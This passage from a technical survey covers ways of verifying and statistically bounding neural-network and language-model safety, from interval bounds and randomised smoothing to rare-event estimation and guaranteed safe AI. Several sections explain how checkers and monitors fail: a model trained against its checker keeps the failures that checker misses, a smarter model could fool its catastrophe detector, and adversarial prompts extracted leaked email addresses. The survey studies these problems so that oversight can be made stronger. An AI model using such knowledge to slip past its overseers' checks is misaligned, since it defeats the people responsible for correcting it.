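Intervals work better on some kinds of network than others. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tests them on models that read a text in order and carry forward a summary, updated at each word. The bounds stayed useful over long texts for models whose updates multiply the summary by nonnegative numbers. In one family, the largest change to a word that the method could certify grew 10- to 18-fold as the word moved from 1 to 1,024 positions back, because distant words matter less. On several of these models, plain intervals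 certified more documents against synonym swaps than a method that adds straight-line bounds.

Certified training changes the network to make bounds tighter, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give current figures for image classifiers trained this way. CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has larger ones in 200. Brightness is measured in 255 steps, and every colour value in the picture may change by up to the stated number of steps.

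| Pictures and permitted change | Network | Right answers | Right and proved stable | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary training gets more than 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures right, so protection against 2 steps lowers accuracy by over 10 percentage points and protection against 8 steps lowers it by nearly 40. The verifier may be the reason the wide network looks worse than the standard one at 2 steps. If all the undecided pictures were stable, the wide network would be ahead, by 74.6% to 72.6%.

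Of 60,000 problems across six networks, 2,994 reached the time limit without an answer. Together they took almost 35 days of computing. An overseer who required such a proof for each picture might wait 17 minutes over a picture that the network classifies in milliseconds.

### Transformers and language models

The transformers in the contest had about one two-thousandth as many weights as VGG-16, yet the winner left 77 of the 200 problems involving them unsolved. Attention multiplies numbers that all depend on the input, but interval arithmetic treats these numbers as unrelated. If x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives x × x a range from −1 to 1, although a square is never negative. Later layers then start from ranges that are too wide.

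Proofs about language often don't cover the language model itself. The sentence classifiers in the contest decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that classifies the list. To choose which lists the proof would cover, the designers generated rephrasings of a sentence and drew the smallest box around their lists. The list for a new rephrasing may fall outside the box, so a proof doesn't cover everything a user could type. A counterexample may also be a list that no sentence produces.

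Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, look for a fixed string that provably "overwhelms" a model, meaning that the output stays the same whatever text follows, up to a given length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ ways to add 20 of them, but their algorithm's running time grows only as roughly the cube of the added length. They tested it on a transformer with one layer. The property would protect a model's answer from hostile text, but only because nothing the user adds can change it.

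Proofs about pretrained language models have mostly covered single layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million weights, slightly fewer than VGG-16. One property it considers is whether a part of the attention mechanism keeps giving most weight to the same word when the input changes slightly. The method accepts input regions of many shapes, whereas intervals and CROWN start from boxes. In the first layer of BERT-tiny, a much smaller model, regions built around sets of paraphrases revealed a difference between two parts of the attention mechanism that small balls around the input did not reveal.

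Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask whether people can trust the tools used to interpret language models. These tools replace part of a model with a simpler stand-in whose internal features people can label, such as "growing a pathogen". Ladner and Althoff prove limits on how far the stand-in can differ from the real layer when someone swaps words for synonyms. In GPT-2, the differences were substantial and grew in later layers. Training a stand-in for verification cut the proved limit at one layer by about 90%.

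Even then, only two or three of the stand-in's 20 strongest features provably survived the changes. This may be partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to small changes, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next word 21% of the time. To cover the whole model, each layer's proved output range would have to fit inside the input range assumed in the next proof. At one layer, the assumed range was about five times too small.

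*BlockCert* (2025) works with TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, and bounds the difference between the model and a version reassembled from separately checked blocks. An error in one block can grow by a factor of L in each later block. If each of TinyLlama's 22 blocks adds an error of at most 0.01, the bound on the total error is 0.22 when L = 1 but about 42,000 when L = 2, which is too large to be useful.

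*BlockCert* proves in Lean that its conclusion about the combined errors follows from its assumptions, but it does not prove all of its assumptions about the real model. It assumes limits on L, estimates some errors from observed inputs, and explicitly makes no claim about all inputs.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Knowing how a network works can make a proof much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

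By studying the weights, they found that each network pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. When a number increases by 1, the attention it receives grows about 3.4-fold. They then wrote proofs that used more or less of this explanation:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Use the separate paths through the network | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
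| Use most of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The proof with 2²⁵ operations relies on a convexity property. If a network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related sequences with four. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million and loses less than 5 percentage points. The shortest proof replaces parts of the network with simpler approximations and uses worst-case bounds for what they leave out. This cuts the work by a further factor of 16 but loses another 25 points.

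These proofs establish the statistical claim from the first section, with every input equally likely. A bound of 95.3% doesn't identify which answers are wrong. A pointwise check does better on this task, because a checker needs at most eight comparisons to confirm that the answer is one of the four numbers and that none of them is larger. With the same amount of computation as the 2²⁵ proof, it could check about four million answers, a quarter of all possible inputs, and it would never accept a wrong one.

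Later work extended the method to harder arithmetic. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes earlier proofs for transformers that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) and related operations. In those proofs, more detailed explanations gave better bounds. The paper also tries to build proofs from crosscoders, which describe several layers of a network with one shared set of features. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs mainly as a test of explanations, since a good explanation should allow a short proof of a tight bound.

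The main obstacle is again the way errors combine. Gross and colleagues found that small leftovers in several matrices hardly affected the real network. But they couldn't explain why the leftovers didn't reinforce each other, so the proof had to allow for the worst combination. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude too large, so the proved accuracy was trivial. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation that people could understand. Their networks had a single layer, and deeper networks give errors more chances to build up.

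### The network in the proof and the program that runs

Rounding affects the network as well as the verifier. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from an ordinary processor, so two machines can give slightly different outputs for the same weights and input. Even if a proof in exact arithmetic shows that an output is at most 5, the real program might produce slightly more.

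A margin covers rounding error if someone can bound that error. If the proved limit is 4.9 and rounding never adds more than 0.01, the dose stays below 5. PyRAT, which came third in the contest, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

The contest's organisers had to decide what counts as a counterexample when rounding can affect the result. Earlier rules tolerated small violations of the conditions, so one tool could prove a property while another returned a "counterexample" just outside the permitted region, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly inside the region. If the output misses the condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the result in very close cases can still depend on the software that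 runs the network.

Compression can change a network far more than rounding does. Developers often quantize a network, storing its numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time. Suppose someone stores the toy insulin model's weights as multiples of 1/32. The weight 0.02 becomes 0.03125, and the dose at a reading of 350 rises from 5 units to 8.9. The proof for readings up to 350 is still correct for the original network, but the pump now runs a different one. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) bounds such differences by tracking shapes that contain every possible value. Adding this bound to a proof about the original network could extend the proof to the compressed one, if the margin is large enough.

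Retraining also invalidates the proof, and the new network may need a different argument as well as a new calculation. A gate avoids all these problems because it compares the number the program produced with 5. The overseer still has to verify the checker's arithmetic, but this is much easier for one comparison than for millions of multiplications.

### What AI theorem provers change

AI has already reduced the work of building verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used Anthropic's Claude Code to create Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 contest, in two months. It solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no incorrect answers. AI systems that write long Lean proofs may similarly make it easy to prove a verifier sound, or to look for a new argument after each retraining.

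A better prover can find short proofs that people miss, but a true property may have no short proof. Most complexity theorists believe that NP differs from co-NP, the class of problems where every "no" has a short certificate. If they are right, for any proof system there are safe ReLU networks whose shortest safety proofs grow faster than any polynomial in the network's size.

Computers can check very long proofs. In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, a question about colouring whole numbers, with a computer-checked proof of about 200 terabytes. But no computer could check a proof that has to treat 2³⁰⁰ cases separately. Success in mathematics is also only weak evidence that such proofs will work for networks, because mathematicians tend to study statements they expect to be true for a reason, while a network may be safe in a region only because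 millions of small effects happen to cancel.

AI may help more by producing networks that have short proofs. Ladner and Althoff recommend designing language models with verification in mind, and their results show that training can tighten a proved limit considerably. Certified training reduces accuracy, which suggests that designing networks for verification would too.

### What aviation certifiers ask for

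Aviation regulators have had to decide what evidence to accept while these limits remain. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) describes the approach of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA's 2020 roadmap started with systems that assist people and aimed for autonomous commercial flights by 2035. EASA published its first guidance for Level 1 systems, which assist a human, in 2021 and extended it in 2024 to systems that work in a team with humans.

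The 2021 guidance calls for a trustworthiness analysis, learning assurance, explainability, and measures to reduce the remaining safety risk. *Learning assurance* means planned, documented work to find and correct errors in the data and the training, and to show that the model performs well enough on inputs it hasn't seen. It includes checks on the data, the trained model, and the version that will run on the aircraft's hardware, which may differ from the trained model.

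In a 2023 report, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied how formal proofs can contribute to learning assurance. Collins also supplied a contest benchmark of networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. One property to check is that the estimate changes in the expected direction when certain sensor readings get worse. The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 weights, and seven tools solved all 62 problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. Current tools can handle networks of this size, at least for properties that engineers can write down.

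EASA accepts in its guidance that developers may be unable to explain or verify a learned component completely. It doesn't require them to prove that every output is safe, but it expects them to reduce the remaining risk by other means, such as a monitor or a conventional backup system.

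## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

An overseer who can't prove that a system meets its specification on every input can still test it and bound how often it fails. This establishes the statistical claim from the first section, that the system violates the specification with probability at most ε on inputs drawn from a distribution D. Testing only requires running the model, so it works for networks of any size, but it takes many trials when failures have to be very rare.

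### The rule of three

Suppose each use of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is below 5% for some value of p, a clean test would have been a surprise, so we reject that value. The largest p we can't reject solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), so setting it equal to 0.05 makes pn about −ln 0.05, or 3.0. After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

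| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures it allows in ten million uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.01 |

At 288 doses a day each, the 10,000 pump users from the first section would receive ten million doses in three and a half days. Even after 300,000 clean trials, about 100 of those doses could still be unsafe.

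The 95% describes the reliability of the test procedure rather than the safety of any one system. If a developer tests 20 versions that each fail slightly more often than the bound allows, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass with no failures. A developer who keeps retraining and retesting until a version passes therefore has weaker evidence than the bound suggests. Raising the confidence level to 99.9% changes the 3 in the bound to 6.9, so establishing the same failure rate takes more trials. A single failure in n trials raises the 95% bound to 4.7/n.

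The rule assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300,000 trials are 300 glucose readings from each of 1,000 patients. If the model tends to either succeed on all of a patient's readings or fail on all of them, the test is closer to 1,000 independent trials, and the bound is 3 in 1,000.

Such a guarantee also assumes that inputs in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. If a change of use makes every input at most k times as likely as before, the failure rate rises at most k-fold. If a kind of reading made up one in a million test inputs but makes up one in a hundred at a new clinic, k is at least 10,000, and a bound of 1 in 100,000 becomes 1 in 10 at best. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that even rewording a request, with no attempt to attack the model, can change the probability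 of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

An adversary can break the assumption that inputs in use follow the same distribution as the test inputs. If one input in ten million causes a failure, 300,000 random trials have a 97% chance of missing all such inputs, but an adversary who finds one can submit it every time.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against an adversary by using randomness that the overseer controls. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard form of this guarantee in 2019. The method turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. It makes noisy copies of an input x by adding random noise to each number in x, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g gives the answer that f gives most often on these copies.

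Suppose f gives the answer A on at least a share p_A of the noisy copies, where p_A is more than a half. Then g answers A for every input within this distance of x:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Here Φ⁻¹(p_A) is the point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations above the mean, that has a share p_A of the area to its left. For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 99%, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33, so R is 1.16.

The theorem holds because moving x by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the share of A can fall. The share falls most if f switches answers at a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, and even then it is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which is greater than 1/2 when r is less than R.

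Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the overseer estimates it from samples. If the network answers A on all 100,000 noisy copies sampled, then with 99.9% confidence it would give another answer on at most 6.9 in 100,000 of all possible noisy copies. The certified distance is then 3.8σ. Sampling a million copies would increase it only to 4.3σ. Adding more noise also increases the distance, but makes the picture harder to classify.

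The 99.9% is a probability over the noise drawn to compute the certificate, so an attacker can't lower it by searching for a bad point within the radius R. The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier g, not the original classifier f, so the system has to answer by a vote over noisy copies of the input. That vote also uses a finite sample, which adds its own small chance of error.

Cohen and colleagues reported that their ImageNet classifier was both correct and certified within a distance of 0.5 on 49% of photographs. Mangal and colleagues note that the sampling takes so much computation that researchers typically test these methods on only 1% of ImageNet's validation pictures. They also note that some certificates may be false.

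### Conformal risk control

Many gates have an adjustable threshold. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) sets it from labelled examples so that the average loss stays below a chosen level α. Suppose a gate gives each proposed insulin dose a risk score and releases the dose if the score is low enough. Let λ be the gate's strictness. For each of n past proposals that doctors have judged, the loss Lᵢ(λ) is 1 if the gate would release an unsafe dose and 0 otherwise. The method picks the smallest λ for which

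(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 examples and α = 1%, the gate may release at most nine unsafe doses among the examples. The guarantee for the next proposal is

E[Lₙ₊₁(λ)] ≤ α

In this case, the probability that the next dose is both unsafe and released is at most 1%. This probability is an average over both the examples and the next proposal, so an unlucky set of examples can still produce a gate with a failure rate above 1%.

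The extra 1 is the largest loss the next proposal could have. If we knew its actual loss, we could choose the threshold so that the average loss over all n + 1 cases was at most α. If the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the next proposal is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss would equal that average. The real threshold is at least as strict, because we calculate it using a loss of 1 for the next proposal. A stricter threshold never increases the loss, so the bound still holds.

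This argument fails if greater strictness can increase the loss. For example, the share of released doses that are unsafe can rise, because a stricter gate may reject mostly safe doses. The guarantee therefore doesn't directly limit that share, just as the error bound for a Self-Proving model's verifier doesn't limit the share of accepted answers that are wrong. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which applies the method to controllers, also requires the strictest setting to keep the loss within α in every case. Withholding every dose meets this requirement for the insulin specification.

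Even with no losses among the n labelled examples, conformal risk control can't guarantee a limit α on the average loss below 1/(n + 1). A limit of one in a billion therefore requires about a billion labelled examples. The rule of three requires three times as many because it gives 95% confidence in a bound on the rate, while conformal risk control limits only the average.

In *Training-Aware Risk Control for Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapies Quality Assurance* (2025), a model predicts how well a machine will deliver a planned radiation dose. The method limits how often the model's whole predicted range lies above the 95% pass mark when the true result is below it. Average loss can be low despite a few disastrous cases, so *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the guarantee to the average loss over the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. This guarantee still requires exchangeable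 data and a loss that never increases as the method is made stricter.

Other work relaxes the method's requirements. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adjusts the probabilities with which a model picks its actions, so it can handle losses that have no threshold to adjust. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) allows the data to drift but adds a term to the bound for the size of the drift, which an overseer usually doesn't know.

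### Certificates for language models

A statistical certificate for a language model covers a specified distribution of prompts. *Lumos* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The certifier draws N independent prompts from the distribution, counts the acceptable responses, and computes an interval with the Clopper–Pearson method. With confidence 1 − δ over the draw, the interval contains the true probability of an acceptable response to a random prompt. For example, if 299 sampled prompts produce no unsafe responses, the certifier can conclude with 95% confidence that responses are safe at least 99% of the time. The guarantee does not apply to prompts from a different distribution.

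*BEAVER* (2025) separates the randomness of the prompts from that of the responses. A language model assigns an exact probability to every possible response, so a program can add up the probabilities of the violations it finds instead of sampling responses. BEAVER uses this kind of calculation to find bounds that are certain to contain each prompt's probability of a violation. It draws 300 prompts per task, and only generalising from these to other prompts is statistical.

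One task used adversarial prompts designed to extract email addresses from the leaked Enron messages. A prompt counted as risky if the model revealed one of these addresses with probability above 10%. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution were risky for each of the five models tested. The five confidence intervals overlapped, so the test couldn't show that any model leaked less than the others.

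Sampling only one response per prompt can miss most of the requests that a model might answer harmfully. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any tricks to get around the models' training. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

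Another model classified the answers as harmful or safe, and its errors also add up across answers. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if no answer were harmful. False alarms may therefore explain part of the increases.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability of a harmful response to a single prompt. With plain sampling, the lower bound is usually zero because no harmful response turns up. The paper raises this bound, while keeping it rigorous, by guiding the model towards harmful responses. A lower bound can justify rejecting a model, but approving one requires an upper bound.

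### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) posed the problem of estimating the probability of an event too rare to appear in any practical sample. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. They used transformers with one, two or four layers, which read random tokens and output the most probable next token. The task was to estimate how often that output would be a particular token. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, by running about four billion inputs.

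*Importance sampling* estimates the probability of a rare event by making the event more common in the samples and correcting for the change. If p(y) is the real probability of a case y and q(y) is its probability under the altered sampling, each case that shows the event counts as p(y)/q(y) instead of 1. Suppose a harmful answer normally has a probability of one in a million, and one in ten after the change. Each harmful answer then counts as 0.00001. If 100 of 1,000 samples are harmful, the estimate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, which is the correct one in a million.

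*Activation extrapolation* fits a distribution to the network's activations on ordinary inputs, then calculates how often activations from that distribution would produce the rare token. One version splits the activations from each input into a part that favours the token and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, but the calculation treats the two parts as independent.

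Wu and Hilton found importance sampling more accurate than extrapolation, and both better than plain sampling. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that Wu and Hilton corrected each method's estimates using the true probabilities before comparing them, and nobody would have those probabilities in practice. Without the correction, importance sampling often estimated zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them, while extrapolation usually overestimated.

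Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into more common steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, nine steps with a probability of one in ten each give a probability of one in a billion. The method's estimates were less biased than those from extrapolation but varied more from token to token. Parulekar and Liu describe the estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. The true values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens, because four billion inputs contain only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event.

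Later work estimates the probability of rare responses to a fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate harm probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by adjusting a copy of the model until it produced the event often. Most of their events were the appearance of a particular token, whose probability they could calculate accurately another way. For the rarest of these, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average across events.

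A factor of 16 may be good enough to decide which risks to investigate. A worse problem arises when an event can happen in a way that the altered model rarely produces. Suppose the harmful answer in the example can also arise by another route, with a probability of one in 10,000 under both the real and the altered sampling. A run of 1,000 samples misses this route 90% of the time, and the estimate is then about 100 times too low, with no sign of the error in the sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that stable results on the routes they observe can't guarantee that they have covered the others.

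ARC wants to calculate such probabilities from the network's structure instead of estimating them by sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Multiplying the probabilities requires knowing from the structure that the events are independent.

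*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) achieves part of this for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. These are simple networks in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. The method starts with the averages and correlations of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without running the network on any inputs. For instance, if the input to a ReLU unit follows a standard normal distribution, the unit's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

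In tests on rare events in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method used about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples. Its typical error was below 30% even for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, which that many samples would almost always miss. For ordinary averages, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers.

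Training creates a bigger obstacle. The method keeps track of simple correlations and ignores most complicated ones, which are small in a wide random network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that some of these can become important in a trained network. ARC hopes to keep a record of the important ones and update it during training, but hasn't yet shown how. The inputs must also follow a distribution with an exact formula, which real prompts don't.

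### When a model and a checker fail together

Suppose a model gives an unsafe output on a fraction p of inputs, and a checker would accept an unsafe output on a fraction s of inputs. If their errors are independent, the model gives an unsafe output and the checker accepts it on a fraction ps of inputs. If p and s are both one in 1,000, ps is one in a million.

This calculation is tempting because it needs little testing. About 3,000 clean trials of the model and 3,000 of the checker support the two rates, while testing the combination directly would take three million. The assumption of independence takes the place of nearly all the missing trials. Without it, the combined rate could be anything from zero to one in 1,000.

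Inputs that are difficult for a model are often difficult for its checker too. Suppose one input in ten is a blurred photograph of a prescription. The model and the checker each fail on 1% of these, independently, and never fail on clear ones. Each has an overall error rate of one in 1,000, but they fail together on one input in 100,000, ten times the rate given by multiplying their overall error rates. If they were trained on the same data and misread the same handwriting, they may fail together on nearly every input that either gets wrong.

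If a model produces an unsafe output with probability p, the probability that it produces one and the checker misses it is p times the checker's miss rate on that model's unsafe outputs. The soundness error of an interactive proof gives a stronger guarantee, because it limits the miss rate for every wrong answer, whichever model gives it. Consensus sampling, explained in a later section, uses several models and assumes that enough of them are safe, but doesn't assume that their errors are independent.

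Training a model against its checker destroys any independence between their failures. Suppose a model produces ten kinds of unsafe output, each on 0.1% of inputs, and the checker catches nine kinds but always misses the tenth. Then the model's unsafe rate is 1%, the checker's miss rate is 10%, and unsafe outputs get through on 0.1% of inputs. Training that penalises whatever the checker catches can remove the nine kinds. The model's unsafe rate then falls to 0.1%, and an overseer who still uses the old miss rate would calculate that unsafe outputs get through on 0.01% of inputs. The real rate is still 0.1%, because the checker misses all the remaining unsafe outputs. If the tenth kind earns a high reward, training may also make it more common.

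*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the average error of a language model that judges another model's outputs, with a stated confidence over the draw of the labelled sample. The bound holds for a whole family of judges at once, so the overseer can choose among them after seeing the data. The paper explicitly requires the judged model to keep the same weights, decoding procedure, system prompt and distribution of prompts. If that model is trained against the judge, the overseer needs a new bound based on the trained model's outputs.

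A new certificate requires labels from something more reliable than the judge. ARC warns that a model smarter than its catastrophe detector could find ways to fool the detector, and the same outputs might fool the people who supply the labels. Keeping a second checker out of training helps, as long as the developer doesn't use it to choose between models. Picking the model with the fewest flagged outputs from a hundred candidates favours models whose errors that checker misses, even though none of them was trained against it.

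## Specifications and world models in guaranteed safe AI

The insulin specification used so far limits the dose, but the patient cares about its effect. Two units may be right on most days but dangerous just after a long run. To judge a dose by its effect, an overseer needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of what an output would cause outside the computer.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents a general approach to AI safety built around world models. It calls an AI system *guaranteed safe* if the system comes with a quantitative guarantee based on three components. The world model predicts the effects of what the system does. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, which outsiders can audit, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

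Suppose that each unit of insulin lowers one patient's glucose by 40 to 60 milligrams per decilitre over the next four hours if the patient doesn't eat, and that the specification requires glucose to stay at 70 or above. (These numbers are invented.) At a reading of 200, the dosing model proposes 2 units. That dose lowers glucose by at most 120, to 80, so the verifier accepts it. A dose of 3 units could lower glucose by 180, to 20, so the verifier rejects it.

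In guaranteed safe AI, a world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Each distribution describes uncertainty with known odds, such as how often a sensor fails. The model returns a set of them because some odds are unknown, and the verifier has to consider every distribution in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as uncertainty with unknown odds, since they doubt that anyone can build a model of a person that is both accurate and readable. For example, a world model for a self-driving car could allow a pedestrian to take any path at up to running speed, without predicting which one.

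The framework covers both aims because the verifier can prove something about the AI system or only about its output. A proof about the system is a universal claim about its policy, the rule that turns every possible history of observations into an action. A proof about an output covers only that output, such as one dose or one plan. The two overlap when the output is itself a controller or another program, as discussed earlier.

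### Three scales

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways to build each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model (0 to 5) | None, or a trained black-box simulator | Causal models that a learned system generates (2) or that experts have fully audited (3) | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law (4); no model, because the specification covers every possible world (5) |
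| Specification (0 to 7) | None, human judges' intuitions, or plain language that a black-box AI interprets | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3); logic with learned concepts inside it (4); AI-written parts that people audit (5) | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety (6); everything humans might want in every context (7) |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | None, or various kinds of testing (1 to 3) | Automated searches for failures (4 and 5), including some that would cover every input if they ran forever (6 and 7) | A search with a known limit on what it has missed (8); a sound bound on the probability of failure (9); the same with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

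"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" requires a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10 for strong guarantees. This excludes ordinary testing and red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. The paper's formal definition is looser because it also allows an estimate that approaches the right bound only as computation grows. Such an estimate is of little use to an overseer who has to decide today, unless they know how far it still is from that bound.

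A high level on one scale doesn't make up for a low one on another. The limit of 5 units from the first section needs no world model, so it is at level 5 on the world-model scale, and a single comparison proves that a dose obeys it. But the specification is only a limited hand-written rule, so it permits 2 units even after a long run. Likewise, a perfect proof that uses a black-box simulator is only as trustworthy as the simulator.

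### What the verifier doesn't prove

The case for acting on a verified output has three premises:

1. The output's real effect is among those the world model allows.
2. Every effect the world model allows meets the specification.
3. Every effect that meets the specification is acceptable.

The verifier proves only the second. Better theorem provers therefore help with that premise and leave the other two where they were.

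The first premise fails for the insulin patient if exercise makes each unit lower glucose by 70. The 2 units that the verifier accepted then take the patient from 200 to 60, even though the proof contains no mistake. The overseer can cover exercise by widening the range in the world model to 30 to 70 per unit. This makes the first premise easier to believe but the system less useful, because the largest acceptable dose at 200 falls to about 1.86 units. On a day when each unit lowers glucose by only 30, that dose leaves the patient at 144, which is safe but a poor treatment.

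How wide a range of possibilities a world model must cover depends on the subject. The rules of chess are an exact world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that these rules are far simpler than a policy that plays well. They take this as a reason to expect that writing a readable world model is easier than interpreting a network. The comparison is most convincing where people made the rules, as in chess or software. For brakes, pumps and power lines, engineers have measurements and well-tested equations, and can often state how far off these may be. The effects of a chatbot's medical advice depend on who reads it, what medicines they already take and whether they follow it. A range that covers all of those possibilities includes serious harm for almost any advice, so the verifier would reject nearly all of it.

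Dalrymple and colleagues give a small calculation for a world model that is sometimes wrong. If it errs with probability at most e at each step, a proof that covers n steps should hold in the real world with probability at least

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is about 37%. A pump that proposes a dose every five minutes takes 1,000 steps in three and a half days. To keep the bound at 99% for a year, e would have to be below about one in ten million.

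The bound is a minimum, and the real probability may be much higher because many errors do no harm. But the formula holds only if e limits the chance of an error at each step, regardless of what happened before. If e is only the average chance per step, errors could occur at different steps in different runs, yet every run of 1,000 steps could contain one, so the guaranteed probability is zero. Verifying shorter stretches doesn't remove the problem. A proof over 10 steps holds with probability at least 99%, but the bound for a hundred such stretches in a row is again 37%, unless fresh measurements make the model more accurate each time.

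A capable planner can make the world model's errors more harmful by searching for plans that the model rates highly. Suppose the model badly overrates one plan in 1,000. A system that picks an acceptable plan at random will rarely pick an overrated one, but a system that compares 10,000 plans will find about ten, and may well propose one because its predicted result is better than the rest. The value of e measured on ordinary plans is then far too low for the plans the system proposes.

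The third premise concerns the specification, and the same kind of search can exploit its gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law: a measurable proxy for harm may match people's judgement well in normal use but stop matching it once a system optimises for the proxy. They also tentatively define harm. Each outcome gets a utility between 0 and 1, and the context sets a default. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one.

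For example, if the default is 0.7, a dose that leads to an outcome of 0.3 causes harm when no dose would have led to 0.8. A dose that leads to 0.75 does not cause harm, even if a better dose would have led to 0.9. If someone raises the default to 0.8, the second dose becomes harmful too. The definition moves the argument from the word "harm" to the numbers, which people still have to choose, and it is proposed only as a starting point. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* goes further and argues that the limits on specifying safe behaviour are fundamental, not merely practical.

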